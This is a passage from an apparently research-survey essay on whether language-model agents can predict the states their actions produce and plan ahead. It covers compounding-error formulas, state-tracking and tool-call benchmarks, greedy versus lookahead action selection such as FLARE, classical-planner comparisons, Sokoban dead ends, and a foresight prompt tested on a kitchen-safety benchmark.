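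Some failures involve values that the prompt doesn't determine, such as the exact time at which a tool ran or a random identifier it generated. Of GPT-5.4's 202 failures on calls with three or more changes, 28% involved such a value. Excluding those failures would raise its score on these calls from 19% to about 25%, so they explain only a small part of the problem.

In other, less excusable mistakes, models predicted errors that had no basis in the state or the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that a tool would refuse to complete a task because it was already complete, although the state showed it as "in progress". In another case, four models predicted that a tool would reject valid wildlife observations. Three of them attributed the rejection to supposedly invalid latitudes such as 38.75, but the observations broke no rule in the code. An agent that invents violations like these would avoid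 harmless actions.

A model can also predict the right message but get the state wrong. For four of the seven models, this happened in 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes. An agent might therefore correctly expect a tool to report success but be wrong about what the tool will do.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 95% and these scores of 19% to 25% are all for a single step, but accuracy per step depends on how much happens in that step. One tool call can change a dozen facts through code that the model has to trace. Part of the gap may also come from the models, because Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and not GPT-5.6 Sol.

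### Earlier tests

The earlier results were mostly poor too. In 2024 Ruoyao Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a simulator for text games, in which players type actions and read what happens. GPT-4 was at most 59.9% accurate on transitions where something in the game changed. If errors were independent, it would get ten such predictions in a row right less than 1% of the time. It was worse at predicting changes that the environment makes by itself, such as water heating on a stove, than the direct results of an action.

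Also in 2024, Kokel and colleagues tested more than 20 models on ACPBench. The early reasoning model o1 did much better on the multiple-choice questions but improved little on the yes/no ones. Choosing from a list is easier than producing a state, so in 2025 they published a harder version, ACPBench Hard, with open questions. Most models scored below 65% on most of its tasks, and reasoning models also struggled.

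In *From Word to World*, a study from late 2025, Yixia Li and colleagues trained language models to predict what happens next in five text environments. With enough training, the models tracked the state coherently, but their usefulness to an agent depended on how complex the environment was and whether the training data covered the agent's behaviour.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. The chance that the state is still right after k steps is then

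P(k) = pᵏ

The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this chance drops to one half. Setting pᵏ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

k = ln 0.5 / ln p

The same formula with 0.95 in place of 0.5 gives the number of steps that a model can project with 95% reliability.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 95% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | less than 1 step |
| 95% | 13.5 steps | 1 step |
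| 99% | 69 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 51 steps |

Raising one-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes both horizons ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a one-step test. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect and argues that tests with short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The last column matters more for an agent about to do something irreversible, and it is much less encouraging than the one before it.

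Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted this formula to five models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. In the first task, the model rotates and shifts the numbers in a 3 × 3 grid. In the second, it updates seven variables. The third involves ten agents who form alliances and rivalries, where each new link can imply others. The models had to write down the state after every step, but none of them was a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on the second and third tasks:

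| Task | Fitted p | 50% horizon | 5 steps: formula / observed | 10 steps: formula / observed | 50 steps: formula / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.929 | 9.4 | 69% / 58% | 48% / 25% | 3% / 10% |
| Variables | 0.987 | 53 | 94% / 98% | 88% / 90% | 52% / 55% |
| Alliances | 0.863 | 4.7 | 48% / 35% | 23% / 5% | 0.1% / 5% |

For the alliances, the formula puts the 50% point at ln 0.5 / ln 0.863 = −0.693 / −0.147, or 4.7 steps. Claude's real 50% point must be lower if accuracy falls steadily, because Claude already did much worse than the formula implies on the shortest task, which had five steps, but nobody measured that point. For the variables, the formula fits well across the whole range.

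Each observed percentage comes from 40 attempts, so the 5% at the end of the last row is only two correct answers. Chapra and colleagues also compared each written trace with the correct sequence of states. They found that 56% of Claude's right answers on the alliances followed a mistake in the trace, and they regard these answers as lucky guesses.

### Where the formula fails

The results of Xu and colleagues allow a stricter test, since they include single events. If the formula holds, a model's score after one event should predict its score after 16:

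| Model | Correct after 1 event | Correct after 16 events | Formula for 16 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 45% | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 78% | 6% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 9% | 2% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 71% | 32% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 4% | below 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% | below 0.1% |

The formula is almost exactly right for GPT-5.6 Sol and wrong by a factor of about 70 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Even the match for GPT-5.6 Sol disappears on longer lists. 0.95⁶⁴ is just under 4%, but the model got 13% right. (The unrounded one-event score of 183 out of 192 gives 4.6%.)

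The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, which probably explains much of this. Suppose a model has 99% accuracy per event on half of the problems and 91% on the other half, for an average of 95%. After 64 events it still gets 53% of the easier half right and almost none of the harder half. That makes 26% overall, instead of the 4% given by the formula, so the model's successes on long lists come mainly from the problems that are easier for it. Accuracy on Grid-Bench differs greatly between kinds of event and shapes of grid, which shows that its problems do vary in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's results at 16 events also show this. It matched the formula overall because it did better than the formula on two-dimensional grids and worse on four-dimensional ones, by roughly equal amounts.

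Later events can also erase errors. If an agent wrongly believes that the knife is in the drawer, and a later action definitely puts the knife on the counter, its picture of the kitchen is correct again. Let r be the chance that an event repairs a wrong state completely. The probability cₖ of being right after k events then follows

cₖ₊₁ = p·cₖ + r·(1 − cₖ)

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.006, this gives 46% after 16 events and 13% after 64, very close to GPT-5.6 Sol's results. A repair chance of 0.6% per event is therefore enough to explain the difference.

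That doesn't show that repairs happened, because varying difficulty can produce a similar curve. Every model sometimes got a long list right after failing on a shorter version of it, but each list was a separate request, so the model may just have had better luck on the longer one. Other evidence suggests that errors mostly spread. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids had at most five wrong cells, but after 64 events, few did.

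### What earlier mistakes do to later ones

If a single error spoils the result, later errors make no difference. The chance of a perfect run depends only on how likely the model is to make an error at each step when every earlier step was correct. Chapra and colleagues consider the formula too optimistic because one error makes further errors more likely. This is true of many models, but it doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run.

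When errors cluster, the formula pᵏ can be too pessimistic. If a model rarely makes a first mistake but gets nearly everything wrong afterwards, a few bad runs lower its average accuracy per step, and using that average as p underestimates the number of perfect runs. Where errors can be repaired, though, clustering is harmful because a model that keeps making new errors is less likely to get back to the correct state.

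The best evidence of such clustering comes from Sinha and colleagues. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them look up certain words each turn and keep a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge or plan of their own, but their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more mistakes, and larger models were no less affected.

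Reasoning largely removed this effect, and GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The finding suggests that, for an agent without reasoning, software could periodically replace the agent's running account of the state with a verified one. This would correct any errors and remove them as examples the agent might follow.

### Longer reasoning compared with a tool

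The first mistake may itself become more likely as a task goes on. Guo and colleagues use an error rate that rises with the number of steps d:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ·d/L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/L is how much it rises with each step. For GPT-4o their figures are 2% at the start and another 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then at most about

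exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The curve gives 78% at 10 steps and 35% at 30. GPT-4o scored 78% and 34%, but the researchers fitted the curve to those scores, so a close match is expected. The curve falls to 95% at 2.4 steps and to 50% at about 22. Across the twelve models they tested, the 50% point ranged from 19 to 31 steps.

In their main task, unlike the others in this section, the model has to find the steps itself. It gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 elements and has to put them in a target order by swapping neighbours. A program applies the swaps to the starting row and checks the result. The number of steps is the smallest number of swaps that would work. A model could fail because it can't find the right swaps or because it loses track of the row. Losing track is probably the more important cause, since anybody can solve these puzzles by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.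 In the failed attempts the researchers analysed, the most common errors were mixing up positions (35%) and applying a swap wrongly (27%).

They then tried several ways of improving the results on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 17–42% correct |
| Prompt encourages longer reasoning | 0.6–1.2 points better |
| Prompt gives the smallest number of swaps | 3.6–6.9 points better |
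| Training on ideal solutions (one small model) | 0.9 points better |
| Access to an exact solver | 76–94% correct |

The tool helped far more than anything else, but it solved the entire puzzle itself. The model only had to pass the puzzle to the tool and copy out the answer, and the remaining failures came from mistakes in those two steps. A simulator that computes the next state and leaves the choice of action to the model would be a better comparison for an agent, but the experiment did not include one.

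The evidence against longer reasoning is limited in scope. Telling a model to think for longer is different from training it to reason or giving it a larger reasoning budget, and the reasoning models ran only at medium effort. The small reasoning model o3-mini had the longest horizon, 31 steps.

Guo and colleagues suspect a ceiling in the transformer architecture. Larger models did have somewhat longer horizons, and cutting one model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 made no difference, so lack of room for text was not the cause. But the training experiment behind the ceiling used one model with 8 billion parameters and 5,000 examples. In Lee's test, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed all five lists of 1,000 room swaps correctly. Lee supplied the swaps, which makes the task easier, but a general limit of about 30 exact steps should have shown up there too. (Frontier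 models have also begun to write long valid plans, which points the same way.)

A room swap changes two entries, whereas one event in Grid-Bench may require tracing a whole region and updating dozens of cells. That could explain why one model follows 1,000 swaps while another usually fails after 64 events. But neither Grid-Bench nor EnvSimBench includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the model. The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark has no scores for reasoning models.

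### How much of the state a constraint depends on

All-or-nothing scoring is a harsh standard. If a model has a 99.5% chance of getting each cell right, and errors are independent, it will get all 256 cells in a grid right only 28% of the time. But if a rule depends on only three of those cells, the model will get all three right 98.5% of the time.

Most constraints are of this kind. To check the database plan from earlier, an agent needs to predict only the disk use and the number of restorable copies correctly, and can be wrong about every other file on the server. GPT-5.6 Sol's near misses after 16 events had at most five wrong cells in about 250, which would often be accurate enough to check a rule about a few particular cells. Exact-match scores therefore understate how useful a model's predictions could be.

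How much a model can ignore depends on the environment, because other facts may affect the ones it needs. To find out where one person ends up after 1,000 room swaps, the model can follow only that person. In one kind of Grid-Bench event, however, each cell in an area takes a new value based on its neighbours. After three such events, a cell in a two-dimensional grid can depend on 25 cells of the original grid. In the alliance environment, a single new link can change the relationship between two agents it doesn't directly involve, so a model may have to follow nearly everything to answer one question.

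Average accuracy also overstates how well the models predict changes, because it includes all the facts that stay the same. This matters because new violations appear when something changes. In Grid-Bench, every model was less accurate on changed cells than on the others at 16 or more events. In EnvSimBench, the models often overlooked side effects. Among failed predictions for calls that should have made three or more changes, including creating a new record, the models omitted the new record in 68% to 79% of cases. Such a record might be a log entry or an extra copy of some data, which are the kinds of records that privacy and storage rules cover.

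None of these benchmarks directly scores how well models check constraints, and studies that do often ask the model to predict the risk rather than the resulting state. A direct test would ask models to predict only the facts that a rule depends on, both in cases where an action changes those facts and in similar cases where it doesn't, so that it also measures false alarms.

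## Whether step-by-step reasoning amounts to planning

An agent can predict states accurately and still act badly if it picks each action by how good it looks at the moment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language-model agents normally choose this way. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score, and conclude that better reasoning alone cannot turn it into planning. Yet some reasoning models now solve planning problems about as well as the best classical planners, without using any tools.

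### The greedy-policy argument

Wang and colleagues study environments without any uncertainty. The agent knows the current state, what every action does, and a score r̂ for each transition. The return of a sequence of actions is the sum of these scores. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, the greedy policy is

π(s) = the action a that maximises r̂(s, a, T(s, a))

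Missing information can't explain an agent's failure in such an environment, so the cause must be how the agent chooses actions. For their proofs, Wang and colleagues replace r̂ with a score û(s, a), which represents the plausibility the model assigns to an action. They do not assume that û is related to later results.

The first of the paper's three propositions is that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the database agent has taken its snapshot, the disk is at 90 GB, and locking the database scores higher than moving the old backup because locking comes next in the instructions. Neither action earns an immediate reward. One step later, the reward is 0 if the agent locked the database and M if it moved the backup. The greedy agent locks the database and misses out on M, which can be arbitrarily large.

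The second proposition is about beam search, which keeps the B best partial sequences instead of only one. The proof gives the agent one good action with score 0 and B + 1 decoys with score 1. If B is 8, the nine decoys fill all eight places, and the search discards the good action before exploring what follows it.

According to the third, one step of lookahead is enough to solve problems on which every greedy policy of this kind scores zero. In the lock example, an agent that simulates both paths will find M and choose correctly.

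### What the proofs assume

All three are worst-case results. The first proof fixes the scores and constructs an environment in which they mislead the agent. The second requires a different environment for each beam width. In the example above, a beam of ten would keep all ten actions, but the search would still have to rank the finished sequences by their actual reward. Neither proof establishes how often such environments occur.

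Picking the highest score at every step would be optimal if û(s, a) were the true long-run value of an action, meaning the total return if the agent takes it and then acts as well as possible. The failures in the proofs therefore come from the scores, and how well a model's scores reflect later consequences is an empirical question. The scores can also depend on the rules of the environment. If the model's instructions mention that the lock is permanent and the conversion needs 25 GB, it may score the lock lower. The proof changes the environment but keeps the scores the same, so it assumes that the change doesn't affect them.

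The claim about one-step lookahead also depends on which definitions one uses. In the proof, the lookahead agent adds up two rewards, one for the action and one for the step after it:

Value(a) = r̂(s₀, a, s₁) + r̂(s₁, a₁, s₂)

But elsewhere in their appendix, Wang and colleagues define lookahead of depth k as the sum of k rewards. When k = 1, the sum is just r̂(s₀, a, s₁), which their original greedy policy also maximises, so one-step lookahead and greedy choice are the same. As stated, the claim therefore holds only if the greedy agent follows the arbitrary score û and the lookahead agent counts two rewards, which is a horizon of two in the terms used here.

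The main idea survives this correction, but the advantage comes from looking one step further, and the same trick works against any fixed depth. Wang and colleagues prove that if each important reward arrives one step beyond a horizon of k, an agent can lose at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

over a task of H steps, where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 13 steps, a lookahead of two can cost the agent four such rewards, and a lookahead of five can cost it two.

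### Myopic traps

To test whether real models make such mistakes, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, an agent might go from the film to the director, then to the birthplace, then to the country. The state is the agent's position in the graph, and an action is a link it can follow. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained at least one path to the answer.

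The researchers also looked for myopic traps at the first step. A trap is an action that ranks among the best by its immediate score but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, although a better action is available. They compared four ways of choosing actions, including their own method, FLARE:

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
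|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search (width 8) | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead (depth 2) | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

In the first column, the greedy agent falls into many traps by construction, because an action only counts as a trap if it scores well by the measure that agent follows. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose the first action. When they chose a correct one, all the strategies did about equally well afterwards, so the first choice explains most of the difference between them.

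The tasks are short for a study of long horizons. Questions in one of the three datasets need one or two links, and those in another typically need two to four. A bad first step naturally does a lot of damage when the path has only three steps.

### How FLARE works

FLARE stands for Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation. It is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends its effort on the most promising futures. Before each action, it runs 16 simulations:

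1. Start from the current state and follow actions already in the search tree, preferring those with good results so far or few attempts.
2. On reaching a state that is new to the tree, have the language model propose up to eight actions.
3. Have the language model score whole simulated paths, up to three steps long, by comparing them with one another. If a path closely resembles an earlier one, reuse the earlier score.
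4. Pass the score back to every action on the path, so that the value Q of an action is the average score of the simulations that went through it.

The agent then takes the single action with the highest Q, observes the result, and starts again from the new state.

The rule for the first step is to follow the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

where N counts visits and c is 1.4. Suppose FLARE has run ten simulations for the database agent at 90 GB. Three began by locking the database and scored 0, and seven began by moving the backup and averaged 0.8. The formula gives 1.06 for the lock and 1.55 for the backup, so the next simulation will again begin by moving the backup. An action that no simulation had tried would get 2.12 and go first.

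On average over four models and two agent frameworks, FLARE gave the most correct answers on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

In five of six comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE did better than the much larger GPT-4o with greedy choice, and it almost equalled GPT-4o in the sixth. FLARE still has to limit the number of futures it considers. When it expanded every available action, it needed about 61,000 tokens to match the accuracy it normally reached with 21,000.

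FLARE was also tested in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment where some sensible-looking actions lead to irreversible dead ends. A ReAct agent completed 61.3% of the tasks without FLARE and 77.8% with it. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4%, a difference of less than one task out of 200. This casts some doubt on the claim that good long-horizon behaviour requires explicit search when choosing an action.

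In the graph experiments, every simulated step was also correct, because the software could look up where each link led. An agent on a real server would have to predict the result of each action itself or have access to a simulator.

### Lookahead inside a chain of thought

Because thoughts in the ReAct loop don't change the environment, the database agent can write that locking now would lead to 115 GB, decide to move the backup first, and only then act. It chooses each token by its immediate probability, but its action depends on a predicted later state. A model that chooses tokens greedily can therefore still plan its actions. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't test this well, because their main comparisons used versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which aren't reasoning models.

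There is evidence that the reasoning chains of newer models contain this kind of lookahead. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.0 often produces Blocksworld plans at or near the shortest possible length, and that its reasoning shows signs of simulating the moves.

Describing models as greedy fits better when they have to act one step at a time. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) had four non-reasoning models attempt the same planning tasks both by writing a complete plan and by acting step by step. When acting step by step, a model could ask for the current state at any time, but an action with unmet preconditions ended the attempt.

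All four models did worse in the second form, even though an agent could always have written a complete plan first and then carried it out. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote complete plans after a chain of thought, but at most 40% when it acted step by step. Across all models, agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the likely cause is that agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. Wang and colleagues give a similar diagnosis, but they blame the chain of thought rather than the way the agent acts.

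They also tested a kind of beam search in which the model scores partial plans and keeps the two it scores highest. With three of the four models, this solved fewer tasks than directly asking for a plan, while using about 22 times as many tokens. The differences are too small to be certain with only 40 solvable tasks, but they are what the second proposition predicts if the model scores partial plans poorly.

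A model that can track the state of a problem may still choose its moves badly. In one experiment from *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), models played a board puzzle in which software offered them only valid moves. None of them solved any puzzle, mostly because they kept returning to earlier positions. GPT-5-mini could make valid moves and track the state, but it had no coherent long-term strategy.

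### PlanBench and the Tower of Hanoi

The view that language models cannot plan was well founded a few years ago. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tasks whose solutions a program can check. Its Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and sixteen steps according to Corrêa and colleagues, but models still produced many plans that looked plausible and failed the check. They did worse when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated words, which suggested that the models relied on familiar wording.

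In 2024 the reasoning model o1-preview solved about 98% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 53% of those with disguised names, but it was unreliable on longer tasks. Models without reasoning training did much worse. Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, tested 20 of these models on 160 problems. The best model produced a valid plan for 16.87% of the problems, while a classical planner solved 86.25%.

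In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started a dispute about reasoning models with *The Illusion of Thinking*. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. Reasoning models solved small versions and failed completely on larger ones. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, and giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

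Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the language model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that the longest solutions would exceed the models' output limits, and that several models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution. Lawsen later described his reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but the point about the river puzzle is correct.

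Output limits can't explain every failure on the Tower of Hanoi, since a solution of 1,023 moves would have fitted within them. Writing a program that solves the puzzle shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry it out for a thousand moves. The puzzle is in any case a poor test of lookahead, because anyone who knows the method can find the next move without exploring alternatives.

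### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files as text, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt and could not use tools. The validator VAL checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test.

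Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, was the strongest of the classical planners. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
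| Miconic (a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over the planner comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where solutions repeat the same pattern many times. The planner is clearly better at Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. The planner ran on a single processor core with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, while the language models ran on large clusters of graphics processors.

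The scrambled names test whether models are recalling something from training. Gemini's reasoning shows that it recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. But it lost only seven tasks across the four domains it didn't recognise, the same number it lost across the four it recognised. So familiarity with the domain can't account for most of its score.

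Earlier models failed almost all the tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with scrambled ones. These results refute the general claim that a language model cannot plan without external search, but not the three propositions, which say only that in some environments a bad score leads to a bad choice.

### How long plans can be valid when state predictions are poor

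Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. If errors are independent, a model must make fewer than about one error per 290 steps to have an even chance of completing 200 steps without one. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted only 24% of state-changing calls correctly in the earlier test of tool calls, and models on Grid-Bench usually failed to reproduce a whole grid after 64 events.

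Part of the explanation is that a valid plan requires fewer facts. To unstack a block, the model only has to be right that nothing is on top of it and that the arm is empty. It can be wrong about every other tower, as long as it corrects the mistake before an action depends on it. A PDDL action also lists the few facts it changes, whereas the code behind a tool may change many things.

A planner can also choose actions that keep the state simple. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers. Once all the blocks are on the table, the state is trivial to describe, and mistakes about the original towers no longer matter. On Grid-Bench, a model instead has to follow the events in the test. Only one final grid is correct, while a planning task can have many valid plans.

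A plan's length alone is weak evidence of how far ahead a model looks. The 1,729-step plan was for a lift, in a domain with up to 470 passengers. Carrying them one at a time takes at most four actions each: go to the passenger, let them in, go to their floor, let them out. No action prevents the lift from delivering someone later. A model can therefore solve such a task by following a good rule and keeping careful track of the state, without comparing the consequences of different actions.

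Spanner contains dead ends, since the agent can't walk back for a spanner it has left behind. But picking up every spanner on the way avoids them all, and the best models solved every task. Sokoban is harder because no simple rule avoids all of its dead ends.

### Recognising that a plan can no longer succeed

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Even highly simplified versions were difficult for the reasoning models in *SokoBench* (2026).

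Newer models are much better at Sokoban but still fall into dead ends. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 small puzzles with one to three boxes. The models predicted the result of a single move correctly at least 98% of the time and located the player after a series of moves at least 86% of the time. When they could make up to three moves before seeing the board again, they solved 81% to 87% of the puzzles, depending on the model and on whether the board came as a picture or as text. Of the 140 failed attempts, 131 ended with an irreversible push.

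Both models also played a maze game, in which every move can be undone, and solved 96% to 100% of the mazes. Mazes are also easier than Sokoban in other ways. But poor prediction of the next state clearly doesn't explain the Sokoban failures. A model may not have simulated the fatal push, or it may have predicted the new board correctly without recognising it as a dead end. Recognising a dead end is harder than predicting the next board, because it means judging that every possible continuation fails.

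*FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if a half-finished puzzle can still be solved. On Sudoku, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4o scored 52.4% and the early reasoning model o1 scored 81.0%. GPT-4o recognised only 6.4% of the unsolvable boards, so it nearly always answered that a board could be solved. In a simpler game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24 and has far fewer ways to continue, it recognised 95.6% of the unsolvable positions.

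Some of the unsolvable boards already broke a rule, for example by having the same digit twice in one row, so these scores don't separate noticing an existing mistake from foreseeing a later one. Even when told that a board was unsolvable, most models were worse at going back a step than at finding a valid move on a solvable board.

Models also tend to treat impossible tasks as solvable. In experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. None of these was a reasoning model, but o1-preview, a reasoning model that solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, recognised only 27% of the impossible ones. A good score on solvable tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stop when it should.

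### Stated rules and unstated hazards

In the planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, the files contain all the relevant information, and the prompt includes a reminder that every action must be applicable. A model that solves such a task can combine stated rules over many steps. Its success doesn't show whether it would check for consequences without the reminder, or notice a danger that the files don't mention, such as those in SIMMER's kitchen.

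Solving the scrambled tasks, in which random strings replace meaningful names, is good evidence that a model can plan without relying on what words mean. It doesn't show that the model can notice unstated hazards, because a model has to recognise a knife or a backup to know what could go wrong with it. If the action "delete the old backup" appears as a random string, with freeing 20 GB as its only listed effect, nothing in the task suggests that it is risky.

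A model could use its general knowledge to object when the names are ordinary, but this would not raise its score, because VAL checks a plan only against the rules in the files.

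## Whether prompting can elicit forward projection

If a prompt could make an agent look ahead, developers would not need a simulator or further training. Elicitation means bringing out an ability the model already has, so a prompt that works by supplying a missing fact does not count as elicitation.

### What would count as elicitation

Suppose a developer adds a paragraph to the database agent's prompt, and the agent stops locking the database at 90 GB. The paragraph may have led the agent to work out the disk use after each step. It might instead have told the agent what to check, with a sentence such as "check that the conversion will fit before you lock". Or the agent may have written three times as much as before, and any extra reasoning would have helped.

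To show that an instruction elicited forward projection, a researcher has to keep the model, its settings, its tools and its information the same, change only the instruction, and compare the results at equal token cost. Cost matters because extra text can help or can be a waste. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares reasoning models with and without their thinking phase. At comparable token budgets, the models mostly did better without it by pass@k. (That measure allows several attempts, so the finding itself may not apply to an agent about to lock a database.)

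*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this standard, although it varies the amount of reasoning and not the instruction. It stops an agent mid-task and copies its history, environment, memory, remaining budget and random state into two branches. One branch gets a short reasoning allowance for the next action and the other gets a long one. Both then continue under the same policy to the end of the task, so any systematic difference in the outcome comes from that one decision. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a forward projection prompt in one branch and an equally long, unrelated prompt in the other.

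### How contamination spreads in SIMMER

SIMMER, the kitchen benchmark of Lu and colleagues, is the most detailed test of a prompt that asks for forward projection. Its 100 cooking tasks come from wikiHow and Instructables and range from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes. The model receives a goal and a specification of the kitchen's objects and actions, then writes a complete plan, typically about 25 steps long. A program runs the plan in the simulated kitchen.

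In one example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, slices vegetables on the same board and serves them as a salad. Every action meets its preconditions. The program also tracks contamination. It marks the board as contaminated when the raw chicken touches it, and marks the vegetables when they touch the board, but nothing stops the robot from continuing.

After the last step, the program reports any ingredients that are contaminated, unwashed or unsafe to eat raw, and any appliances that are still on. Cooking the vegetables afterwards would have removed the problem. If an action's preconditions don't hold, the program records an immediate failure and continues with the next action, so it can find both kinds of failure in one plan.

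The program includes the rule about contamination, but the action definitions that Lu and colleagues print as examples don't mention it. They list the effects of putting an object on a surface as the object being on the surface and the robot's hands being empty. A model that applied these effects perfectly would still predict a clean board. To predict contamination, it would have to use what it learned about raw chicken in training, and do so at the right moment.

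Without special prompting, 83% to 100% of the plans contained at least one failure, depending on the model, and 29% to 56% contained a latent failure.

### What the foresight prompt changed

Lu and colleagues call their prompt "counterfactual foresight simulation". Before committing to a step, the model has to check the current state, the action's preconditions, its effects and any hidden hazards, and revise the step if a check fails. At the end, it must also check that everything is in a safe state. The model does this without access to the simulated kitchen.

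| Model | Latent failures per plan: before / after | Plans with a latent failure: before / after | Plans without any failure: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 / 0.34 | 56% / 17% | 13% / 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 / 0.30 | 29% / 20% | 11% / 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 / 0.37 | 32% / 24% | 17% / 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.66 / 1.23 | 48% / 35% | 1% / 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.73 / 1.32 | 46% / 37% | 1% / 1% |
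| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.09 / 0.92 | 52% / 43% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had 72% fewer latent failures per plan, but the share of its plans with any latent failure fell only from 29% to 20%. The average number of latent failures in an affected plan fell from 3.7 to 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the number of affected plans fell sharply, but the remaining ones still averaged two latent failures each. The program counts every contaminated ingredient separately, so one dirty board can produce several failures. The share of affected plans is more useful to someone who has to eat the meal, and by that measure Claude's improvement is modest.

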